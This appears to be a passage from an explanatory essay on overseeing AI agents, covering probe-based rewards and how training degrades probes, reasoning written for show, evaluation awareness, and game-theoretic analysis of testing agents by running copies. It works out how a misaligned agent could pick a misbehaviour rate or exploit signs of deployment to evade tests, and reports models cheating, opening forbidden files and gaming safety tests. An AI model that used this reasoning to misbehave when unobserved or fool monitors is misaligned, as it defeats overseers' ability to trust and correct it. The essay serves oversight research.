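3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote.
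4. Two more probes, which learned from Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, estimate whether a retraction or a correction has dealt with the error.
5. The reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance. Reinforcement learning then makes well-rewarded responses more likely.

The probes in step 4 read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the same text, rather than those of the model in training. Training therefore can't change how the reward is computed from a given text.

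The probes are far cheaper than the grader they imitate. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better than Gemma at grading Gemma's responses. When the researchers sampled 256 candidate responses to each false claim and used the probes to choose among them, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of its responses that its ratings did not reflect.

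The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 of those points come from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. Another 35 come from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 come from errors the model repaired. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced false claims by around 31%, so the new reward accounts for perhaps half of the 58% reduction.

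The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it did not achieve this by saying less. But the monitoring probes caught only 56% of its false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of the ones they caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not show up in the results. Prasad and colleagues checked some of its labels by hand to guard against this.

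### Reasoning written after the answer

A second system uses a probe to grade the reasoning instead of the answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, want models to stop writing out deliberation once they have settled on an answer. To find that point, they interrupt a solution after each step, tell the model to stop reasoning and answer at once, and check the result. The commitment point c is the first step at which the forced answer is correct. If a solution has T steps, the share written for show is

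(T − c) / (T − 1).

A ten-step solution that already yields the correct answer after step 4 scores 6/9, or about 67%, while one that never yields it scores 0.

Forcing an answer at every step would be too slow during training, so Parekh and Goyal train a probe to recognise the steps that come after the model has committed to an answer. They measure its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen step from after the commitment point above one from before it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and their probe scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on four tasks. The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, as in *Features as Rewards*. The grader can therefore use it to detect that the answer is available before the text states it.

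During training, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Ordinary training reinforces each solution according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The filter sets both the reward and the advantage to zero for any solution whose average probe score is above a threshold.

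Suppose a group has four solutions, of which two are correct and direct, one is correct but padded, and one is direct but wrong. Without the filter, the three correct solutions each have an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. With the filter, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two correct, direct solutions each have an advantage of 1, the wrong one has −1, and the padded one has 0. Training stops reinforcing the padded solution but doesn't push the model away from it.

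Parekh and Goyal compared the filtered models with models trained in the same way without the filter:

| Task | Flagged as for show, without filter | With filter | Accuracy, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Competitive programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

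The best evidence comes from the programming task, where the number of flagged solutions fell from 35 to 10 out of 131. In maths it fell from 3 to 0 out of 500, so there was little padding to remove. At the end of training, the filtered programming model solved 24 problems and the unfiltered one solved 28. *Drop the Act* emphasises the best score each model reached during training, which was higher with the filter. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be chance.

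Because the same probe shaped the training and measured the result, Parekh and Goyal also used a judge, GPT-4.1, that was not given the probe's scores. It rated 49 of 100 programming solutions as faithful without the filter and 73 of 100 with it. Penalising length alone produced the shortest solutions, but the share flagged as for show rose to 37.4%.

The commitment point doesn't necessarily mark when a model commits to an answer. A model forced to answer four-option questions it knows nothing about will still get about a quarter of them right, and everything it writes after a lucky guess is counted as being for show. Checking an answer that turns out to be right is counted the same way, even though checking has a real purpose. Earlier experiments with probes showed that being able to predict a model's answer doesn't prove the model has decided on it. Parekh and Goyal accept that their test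 shows when the correct answer becomes available, not whether the written steps helped to produce it.

### One report, three grades

Suppose the coding agent meets a bug it cannot fix and reports the failure, which is the best thing it could do. But it reports the failure only because a junior developer wrote the code. If a senior developer had written the same code, the agent would have edited the test. Junior developers write 70% of the code it works on. The overseer could give this one report three different grades:

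| What the overseer grades | Question | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Was reporting the right thing to do here? | 1 |
| The reason | Did the choice depend on something relevant, such as the bug? | 0 |
| The disposition | In what share of cases like this would the agent report? | 0.7 |

A team that only wants to know whether its project is in good shape needs the first grade. But if the overseer trains the agent on that grade, the training reinforces whatever led to the report, including the agent's attention to who wrote the code.

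The rewards in *Features as Rewards* and *Drop the Act* grade acts, even though they are computed from a network's activations. That network is a frozen copy, which always produces the same activations for the same prompt and text, so two agents that wrote the same words for different reasons would get the same grade. To grade reasons, the overseer has to examine the network that made the choice.

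Finding information in an agent's activations does not show that the agent used it. The activations may show that the agent knows a junior developer wrote the code, but the agent could ignore this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

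Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, build this distinction into training. A model expresses a concept if the concept appears in its output or activations, and relies on it if changing the concept would change the output. Their example is a model that screens job applications. It may recognise an applicant's gender, but its score should stay the same if only the gender changes. To enforce this, they add a penalty to the training objective:

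penalty = average of ν(z, v)².

Here z is the model's activation, v is the direction in z that represents the concept, and ν measures how strongly the output depends on that direction. Suppose the coding agent's inclination to report is 2 × (evidence that the bug is unfixable) + 3 × (signs of a junior author). In the simplest version of the method, ν is the slope with respect to signs of a junior author, which is 3, so the penalty ν² is 9. Training can bring the penalty to 0 by reducing that slope to 0. The agent would still have information about who wrote the code, which it may need to address the report.

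Grading a model's reasons can catch a fault that isn't visible in any single act. Fel and colleagues studied a training stage that makes the open model OLMo 3 more sycophantic. After this stage, the model more often abandons its answer to a factual question when the user objects. The training data are pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. A language model that judged the replies one by one rated fewer than 1% of them sycophantic, and more of those were among the rejected replies than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. Penalizing reliance on the sycophancy direction in the model's internal activity kept sycophancy at about its level before this stage, and the model still gained the other abilities the stage teaches.

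The disposition grade is the hardest to justify, because it takes 0.3 off a perfectly good report for edits the agent did not make. That is acceptable in training, where a low score need not imply blame and the agent's next project may well have a senior author. As a judgement of this run, though, it penalises the agent for what it would have done in circumstances that did not arise.

A disposition that is never triggered is also hard to measure, though it may leave traces. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, each with a secret word it must not say. Probes could identify the word almost perfectly, even while the models were answering unrelated requests. But the probes were tested on the same models they were trained on, so they may have learned to recognise each model by some other trace. Knowing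 a model's secret word also isn't enough to predict what the model would do with it.

### What training does to the probe

When a probe supplies the grade, training on that grade can make the probe stop working. Suppose an agent writes a harmful answer 40% of the time, and a probe on the agent's own activations scores harmful answers at 0.9 and harmless ones at 0.1. The average score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Training can reduce it to 0.1 by making the agent write only harmless answers, or by changing the activations until harmful answers also score 0.1. In the second case, the agent still writes harmful answers 40% of the time.

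Which of these happens depends on how the score enters the training. Let π(y) be the probability that the agent writes the text y, and g(y) the probe's score for it. The direction in which the average score rises fastest as the weights change is

E[g(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇g(y)],

and training moves the weights the opposite way. The first term changes how often the agent writes each text. The second changes the score of a given text. If the overseer uses the probe only as a reward, it keeps the first term and drops the second. Training "through the probe" keeps both.

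Fel and colleagues compared the two methods on two tasks. In one, they trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B to give fewer harmful answers. In the other, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A file contained the target, and the researchers told the model not to open it. With ordinary training the model soon opened the file every time. With the probe's score subtracted from its reward, it almost stopped doing so and solved at least 96% of the problems honestly. Training through the probe also changed the behaviour, but it had a very different effect on the probe:

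| | Harmful answers (AUROC) | Forbidden file (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| After use only as a reward | 0.84–0.86 | 0.87–0.90 |
| After training through the probe | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 |
| New probe, after training through the old one | 0.84–0.86 | 0.97–0.98 |

For harmful answers, the probe used as a reward stayed almost as accurate as before. For the forbidden file, its error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%, a larger loss than the change in accuracy suggests. Even without the second term, the activations still shift as the weights change. But training through the probe left it little better than guessing on both tasks. When the researchers continued for 400 updates on Mistral, the AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning the probe usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones.

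The last row shows that a new probe could still read the information. An overseer can therefore train another probe after the model changes, but this takes new labeled examples. People can easily label harmful answers by reading them. Reasons are much harder to label because the text doesn't reveal them, which is why the overseer is using a probe in the first place.

A probe that stays accurate can still reward the wrong thing. Fel and colleagues also tried a reward read from a frozen copy of the model. It reduced harmful answers more than training through the probe did, but the models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests. After much longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which correctly received low scores for harmfulness but were useless as answers.

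Ordinary training can also make a probe outdated, even if the probe isn't used as a training signal. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The probes of Fel and colleagues held up better when used as rewards, perhaps because their models trained for at most a few hundred updates. Dingeto restored the probes without new labels by recording the activations of the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs, then fitting a linear map plus a constant shift from one set to the other. This worked in all nine cases tested.

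### Readers with blind spots

A probe tests for a single property that somebody chose in advance. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in ordinary language, so an overseer could give such a model the coding agent's activations and ask why the agent edited a test. These models learn what to report from their own training, and they can learn to leave things out.

The secret words in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment were a test of such readers. One would expect a reader to do best on the kind of model whose activations it learned from. Instead, among models trained entirely on a cooperative version of the guessing game, it did worst:

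| The reader learned from | Correctly named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% |
| Models with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

Probes could still detect the word in the internal activity of the reader that failed to output it. The reader may have learned to ignore the word because a word present in every training example never helps it answer one question rather than another. The gap was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the word, which were hard for every reader. If the same happens with habits, a reader trained on a coding agent that always edits tests could be the least likely to report that habit.

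Some tools for reading activations are trained without labels. A natural-language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The description gets a high score if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Dingeto tested a published pair of these models by making one specific claim at a time false and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the descriptions scored well overall. The test misses some claims that matter, so 2% is a minimum for the share that do. But the score mostly reflected the general topic of the text, so an overseer could not use it to confirm a particular statement about why the agent acted.

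In small synthetic settings, where Dingeto knew what each activation contained, the two models developed a private code in all five runs of standard training. The first model used a false statement as a signal, and the second had learned what the signal meant. Changing the false statement made the reconstruction worse in 53% to 89% of cases, so the statement seemed meaningful. When Dingeto replaced the second model with one trained separately, that share fell to between 8% and 23%, but changing true statements still affected the reconstruction. An overseer who has only the original pair can't make this comparison and would see a high score for a false description of the agent.

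## Testing an agent by running copies of it

An overseer who doesn't trust any reading of an agent's activations can still run the agent and watch what it does. Suppose a company worries that its coding agent might plant security flaws. It gives copies of the agent some practice projects and uses the agent on real ones only if no copy plants a flaw. Here, "test" means a whole practice run, not one of a project's automated checks.

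Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe this kind of testing as a game. An evaluator tests one copy of an AI system, sees whether it complies or misbehaves, and decides whether to deploy the system. If the evaluator deploys it, a second copy acts in the real world. In a well-designed test, neither copy can tell which one it is. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, because the deployed agent is like someone who has forgotten taking the test. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the standard example of an absentminded driver, who must leave a highway at the second exit but can't tell the exits apart.

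Since both copies have the same information, they follow the same policy. A deterministic agent that would plant a flaw in deployment would also plant one in an identical test, so it would never be deployed. An agent that misbehaves at random, with probability q, may pass the test and then misbehave in deployment. This agent couldn't have chosen one probability for the test and another for deployment. It could only have chosen a lower q for both, which would also have raised its chance of passing. So an overseer who finds the flaw can't hold the test behavior fixed and say the agent should have chosen differently in deployment.

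### When misbehaviour pays

Suppose the agent faces n tests and must pass all of them. It gets 1 for behaving in deployment, b for misbehaving there, and 0 if it never reaches deployment. Its expected payoff is

(1 − q)ⁿ × (1 − q + qb).

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is its average payoff once deployed. If the agent raises q slightly above zero, the first factor falls by about nq and the second rises by q(b − 1). A little misbehaviour therefore pays only if b is greater than n + 1. In that case, the best q is

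q = (b − 1 − n) / ((n + 1)(b − 1)).

With one test and b = 4, this is 2/6 = 1/3. The agent then expects 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.33, compared with 1 if it always behaves and 0 if it always misbehaves. More tests change its best policy as follows:

| Tests | Best q | Chance of passing | Chance of passing and then misbehaving | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 67% | 22% | 1.33 |
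| 2 | 1/9 | 79% | 9% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes two effects of such tests. Tests screen agents by catching some that misbehave, and they discipline the rest, who behave in deployment because they might be in a test. In the table, a single test catches a third of the agents that would like to misbehave. With three tests, all of these agents behave, so they do no harm, but the overseer catches none of them and learns nothing about what they want.

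The threshold depends on the agent gaining something from good behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks, and gains nothing from a task on which it behaves. It does best by planting a flaw in each task with probability q = 1/1,001. This gives it about a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws on average in the real tasks. The number of real tasks doesn't affect its best policy, because it multiplies every policy's payoff by the same factor.

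They contrast this with a naive argument for safety, which assumes that a misaligned assistant would misbehave on 1% of tasks regardless of the number of tests. If half of all assistants are misaligned, a perfect record on 1,000 tests would then reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant instead adapts its rate of misbehavior to the number of tests, the same record reduces the chance only to about 27%.

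*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. An agent may then behave well on one kind of task, even in deployment, because it hopes to misbehave on another. A coding agent could write flawless code for small websites to improve its chance of working on a payment system. An overseer who saw only its work on the websites would get a misleading picture of its policy.

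### Would a causal reasoner follow the best policy?

The calculation finds the policy an agent would choose in advance. But when a causal reasoner acts, it considers only the effects of that one action and assumes its other copies will follow the policy whatever it does. If it were sure it was in deployment, it would misbehave and get 4 instead of 1. So its choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to be in the test.

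*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a rule for such beliefs called generalised thirding. Under this rule, the agent's credence in being at a given point is proportional to the expected number of copies there. With one test, there is always one copy in the test and an average of 1 − q in deployment, so the agent's credence in being tested is 1/(2 − q), or 3/5 when q = 1/3.

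If the agent is in the test, behaving leads to deployment, where its other copy will earn 2 on average. Misbehaving earns 0. The two actions compare as follows:

- Behaving is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.
- Misbehaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

The agent has no reason to depart from q = 1/3, so the policy is ratifiable. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved more generally that when all the copies are exact, a causal reasoner who uses generalised thirding can always accept the policy that was best in advance.

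Other beliefs lead to other policies. A "halfer" divides the probability of each course of events equally among the copies in it. At q = 1/3, the agent has a 1/3 chance of failing, in which case it exists only in the test, and a 2/3 chance of passing, in which case it is equally likely to be either copy. Its credence in being tested is therefore 2/3. With that credence, behaving is worth about 1.67 and misbehaving 1.33, so the halfer won't stay at q = 1/3. By the same arithmetic, it settles at a q of about 26% and earns 1.32, slightly less than it would at q = 1/3.

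*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that whether thirding leads to the best policy depends on the decision theory used with it. Good policies are therefore not enough to show that thirding is correct. Suppose an agent chooses once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first choice. Left yields 5 after heads, and Right yields 2 each time after tails. In advance, Left has an expected value of 2.5 and Right has an expected value of 2. An evidential reasoner who uses thirding values Left at 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.67, so it chooses Right. It counts the second choice twice, once in its credence and once by treating its present choice as evidence about the other.

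Even a causal reasoner with the right beliefs may not end up with the best policy, because several policies can be ratifiable. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 for misbehaving in deployment and 1 for behaving. The overseer runs a first test with probability 80% and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. The agent's best policy is to misbehave about 45% of the time, which earns 2.43 on average. But if it expects to misbehave everywhere, behaving once would gain 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 from cases where it passes the first test and there is no second, and lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from cases where there is no test at all. So it keeps misbehaving and earns 2. An overseer who assumed that the agent would find the best policy would expect it to misbehave about 45% of the time, when in fact it always does.

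Finding the best policy is also computationally hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues tried a range of methods on 61 problems, including simulated tests. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on small problems. Faster methods look for ratifiable policies instead, and in the main results they found the best policy wherever the solver had identified it. However, the researchers also constructed a case in which these faster methods end up with an arbitrarily bad policy.

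Some causal decision theorists use the possibility of being a simulation to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the predictor's simulation or the real chooser, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. Cooper and colleagues extend this reasoning to predictors that don't run exact copies, as long as the prediction changes smoothly with the policy. They suggest that an agent could identify with anything that acts exactly as it does. This is easier to accept when the overseer runs the agent than when the overseer reads a probe, since a probe's score doesn't deliberate.

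The approach can fail when predictions jump. For example, an overseer might read q from the agent's weights and deploy the agent only if q is at most 5%, so a tiny change in the policy can reverse the decision. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable theory of where the agent might be would lead a causal reasoner to accept the best policy.

### What the deterrent depends on

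Deterrence by testing fails completely if the agent can always recognise a test. It can then behave well in every test and misbehave in deployment, like the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The overseer's question about deployment becomes coherent again, because the agent could have behaved differently there without changing what it did in the tests. But the tests no longer help the overseer predict what the agent will do in deployment.

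Partial recognition can be almost as damaging. Kovařík and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of where it is and otherwise sees nothing informative. Suppose 30% of real projects contain such a sign, perhaps a payment from a live customer, and tests never do. With b = 4 and two or more tests, the agent's best policy is to misbehave only when it sees the sign. It then passes every test and misbehaves on 30% of real projects, however many tests are added. With two tests and no signs, its chance of passing and then misbehaving on a given project was 9%.

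When some tests contain a sign that never appears in deployment, an agent that sees no sign can infer that it is probably in deployment, and may misbehave for that reason. The overseer can still catch it because other tests lack the sign, and running more tests can help.

The policy also has to stay the same between testing and deployment. If the company retrains the agent or gives it new tools after the tests, the deployed agent may behave differently from the tested copies. Notes that the agent carries from run to run could undo the imperfect recall, since they might show that the tests are over.

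For tests to improve an agent's behavior, the agent must also respond to the risk of failing them. Tests can still catch an agent that misbehaves out of habit at a fixed rate, but they won't make it misbehave less. The agent can respond to the risk without reasoning explicitly. Kovařík and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to eliminate fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. Training could select for the same pattern in an AI system that never thinks about tests.

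Finally, the overseer has to be able to recognise misbehaviour. If the agent can plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, or one that nobody notices, it can do so in every test and still pass.

### How well models recognise tests

Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

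These scores don't show how much deterrence remains. An agent with an AUROC of 0.89 could be fairly good at guessing in every case, or certain in some cases and ignorant in others. It can misbehave safely if it is certain about even a few real projects. The models in *EvalDetectBench* also judged finished transcripts after being prompted to consider the question, but an agent in the middle of a task may never consider it.

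Testers can make tests more realistic by taking real conversations and having the model under test rewrite the last reply. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't remove every clue that the conversation is a test. Transcripts originally produced by Claude models looked more like real use than other transcripts did, even when the model under test had regenerated the last nine messages.

Researchers usually measure spontaneous recognition by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but this count has become less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

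Donnelly and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from the model's activations with probes and two other methods, none of which consistently beat chance. The model mostly responded to obvious cues. When it was told in its instructions that it was the kind of model that uses the sign, it added one to its answers on nearly all the multiple-choice exam questions but almost none of the agent tasks, which are closer to a coding agent's work.

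Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and misinforming it about the evaluation's purpose made them worse. Models that misjudge the purpose of a test may therefore look more dangerous than they are.

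A newer model shows the pattern that would defeat deterrence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the test is for, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice's result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

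In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that reviewers using interpretability tools judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for that model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. To predict how Mythos 5.2 would behave in deployment, an overseer would need to know whether those choices would have been worse if the model had believed the situation was real.

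## Comparing a choice with advice whose results are never seen

An overseer who says the agent should have acted differently claims to know better than the agent. The claim is hard to check because the team carries out only the agent's choice. If the coding agent edits the test and the overseer says it should have reported the failure, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether a long record of such disagreements can show which of the two is better informed.

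Babichenko's main example is a government and an opposition that says what it would have done, where voters see only the results of what the government did. In each round of the model, a decision-maker and an adviser each name one of several options. One of them knows everything the other knows, plus something that allows better choices. An outside observer sees which options they named and how the decision-maker's option turned out, and has to work out which of them knows more.

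In the coding case, the agent is the decision-maker and the overseer is the adviser. Suppose an edit is always worth 2, while a report is worth 3 if it goes well and 1 if it goes badly. Reporting is then better whenever it has more than a 50% chance of going well.

### Honest advice can leave no trace

One might expect honesty to make the observer's job easy. But Babichenko gives an example in which both sides always name the option they think best, and the record looks the same whichever of them knows more. The last two columns give the chance that a report would go well, based on what the better informed side knows:

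| Share of runs | Agent's choice | Overseer's advice | If the overseer knows more | If the agent knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Edit | Edit | 0% | 40% |
| 1/3 | Edit | Report | 80% | 40% |
| 1/3 | Report | Report | 80% | 80% |

The agent and the overseer disagree only in the middle row, where whichever knows more is right. The agent edits on all of those runs, so there are no reports to check. The only reports are in the last row, where 80% go well whichever of the two knows more, so a longer record wouldn't help determine which one does.

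### A contest that finds the better informed side

Babichenko then assumes that each side cares only about convincing the observer that it knows more. Under this assumption, the observer can tell the two sides apart, as long as they name their options at the same time.

The observer uses what Babichenko calls a scoring test, which has nothing to do with the project's automated tests. Each round gets a number that depends on the two named options and the result. If the average is positive, the observer picks the decision-maker, and if it is negative, the adviser. One side, fixed in advance, wins ties. With n options and a result worth u, the score that works is

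u if both name the same option, and −u/(n − 1) if they name different ones.

In this version the agent wins ties, so it tries to match the overseer, and the overseer tries to differ. The agent has to be unpredictable, but an even split between the options isn't best, because the stakes depend on which option it takes. If both sides know that a report would go well, the agent should report 40% of the time. Its average score is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 if the overseer says "report", and also 0 if the overseer says "edit". If both know that a report would go badly, the agent should report two thirds of the time. In general, the best mix gives each option a probability inversely proportional to its expected value.

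Only someone who knows which option is better can play the right mix. Suppose half of all reports would go well, and the overseer knows which ones but the agent doesn't. The agent can't report 40% of the time in the good cases and 67% in the bad ones, because it can't tell them apart. The best it can do is report 40% of the time in both, which loses 0.4 per run on average, so the observer picks the overseer. If the agent knows more, it also knows what the overseer believes. It can then play the right mix for those beliefs and keep its average at zero or above, which is enough for the observer to pick it because it wins ties.

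The general proof uses the same idea. Scores add up over the rounds, so Babichenko can study a single round. Under some simplifying assumptions, it is enough to consider rounds in which both sides know the same things. A scoring test works if the average score in those rounds is zero under best play, and if the side that wins ties needs a different mix whenever a different option is best. The test also works with a limited record of T rounds. The observer picks the agent unless its total score is below −T^(3/4), and the chance of a wrong verdict shrinks exponentially with √T.

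### The price of finding out

This test rewards the agent for taking the better option less often. If one option is worth 99 and the other 1, and the agent and the overseer both know this, the agent takes the better one only 1% of the time and earns 1.98 on average.

Other scoring tests can do only slightly better. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee more than half of the value the decision-maker could have achieved. Tossing a coin already achieves half.

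The proof uses a safe option worth k, where k is large, and a risky one worth either 1 or k³. If p is the chance of the high value, any test that works without ruinous results makes the decision-maker take the risky option with probability

1 / (1 + L(p)),

where L is a straight line that never drops below zero. When p = 1/k, the risky option is worth about k² on average, far more than the safe one. To get more than half of that, the decision-maker has to take the risky option about half the time or more, so L can be at most about 1 at that point. A straight line that stays above zero all the way to p = 1 can then be only slightly higher at p = 0. So even when the risky option is certain to be worth 1, the decision-maker still takes it about half the time and gets roughly k/2 instead of k.

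The limit applies only to scoring tests, which treat every round alike. An observer could run the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. In the other rounds, a small chance of being picked for good results gives the decision-maker a reason to choose well. Babichenko shows that this identifies the better informed side with probability as close to 1 as the observer likes, and that the loss of value becomes negligible in the long run. Both sides know which rounds are part of the contest, whereas companies try to make safety tests indistinguishable from real use.

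### Advice that comes after the choice

Overseers usually comment on a choice after the agent has made it. Babichenko proves that no scoring test works in general when one side sees the other's option before naming its own, whichever side goes first.

To show this, Babichenko imagines the second side playing against nature, which sets the options' values to hurt it. In any test that works, this imaginary game must be worth exactly zero, so the second side can always get zero without knowing anything. If it also won ties, it could always win that way, so the first side must win ties. Whether the first side can keep its score at zero after a given move must then depend on which option is better. That requires comparing two values, but each score can reflect the result of only one option, so no score can make the distinction in every case.

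There is an exception when one option has a known value, like the edit, and the overseer speaks first. The agent's score is then:

| Overseer's advice | Agent edits | Agent reports, and it goes well | Agent reports, and it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Edit | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The overseer wins ties. An agent that knows more than the overseer can average above zero by reporting whenever it sees the advice is wrong and editing otherwise. If the overseer knows more and gives its best advice, the agent's average can't be above zero. Getting this information again makes the team's results worse, because the agent sometimes has to make a report that it expects to go badly to prove the overseer wrong.

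If the agent acts first, no scoring test works even in this simple case. An overseer may know that the edit was a mistake, but it can't prove this because nobody will see the report. The test can't deduct points for editing, because then either the overseer would win some contests in which both sides knew the same things, or the agent would do best to report every time, whatever it knew. The agent must also win ties, so an agent that knows nothing can edit on every run and be declared the better informed side.

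More complicated tests don't solve the problem if the team also wants good choices. Suppose the agent has a signal about each report that is right 75% of the time, and it reports when the signal is good and edits when the signal is bad. In one world, the overseer knows nothing. In another, it sees the agent's signal and, whenever that signal is bad, also learns how a report would go. In both worlds the agent reports half the time, and 75% of its reports go well. The informed overseer would say "you should have reported" after a quarter of the edits. But an uninformed overseer can say the same after a random quarter of the edits, and no result will contradict it because the agent didn't report in those cases. Babichenko uses this imitation argument to show that when the agent acts first, no test with a stable outcome can both identify the better informed side and let the agent always choose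 what is best.

An overseer who names the alternative only after learning the agent's choice can't use the record to prove that it knew better. Its complaint may still be right, but the support has to come from elsewhere, such as a causal model or trials of the alternative. If the overseer also waits for the result, hindsight can distort its advice.

An overseer that can predict the agent has this problem even if it speaks first. In the matching contest, the overseer could foresee each choice, name the other option and win every run without knowing anything about the bugs. To prevent this, the agent would have to use a random draw that the overseer can't see. The test with advice first also fails, because a better informed agent reports if and only if the advice is wrong. An overseer that can predict the agent's response to each piece of advice can therefore work out which advice is right,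 give it, and win the tie using the agent's knowledge.

Babichenko suggests two solutions. The two sides could take turns making the decision, so that the observer can compare their results. For example, the company could follow the overseer's recommendations on some projects and the agent's on others. Alternatively, both sides could forecast the value of the option the agent takes, and the one with the smaller average squared error would win. This is less demanding, but it can fail if the agent's choice reveals what it knows. In the example with honest advice, an overseer who knows how the agent chooses can infer an 80% chance of success from the agent's choice to report. Both sides then make the same forecasts, whichever of them knows more.

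### Forecasts that nobody will check

An overseer could instead ask for forecasts of every action before anyone chooses. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose. Traders bet on what would follow from each action, and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose one. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only the forecasts for the chosen action can be checked. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* adds that bets on the other actions are void, so distorting those prices costs a trader nothing afterwards.

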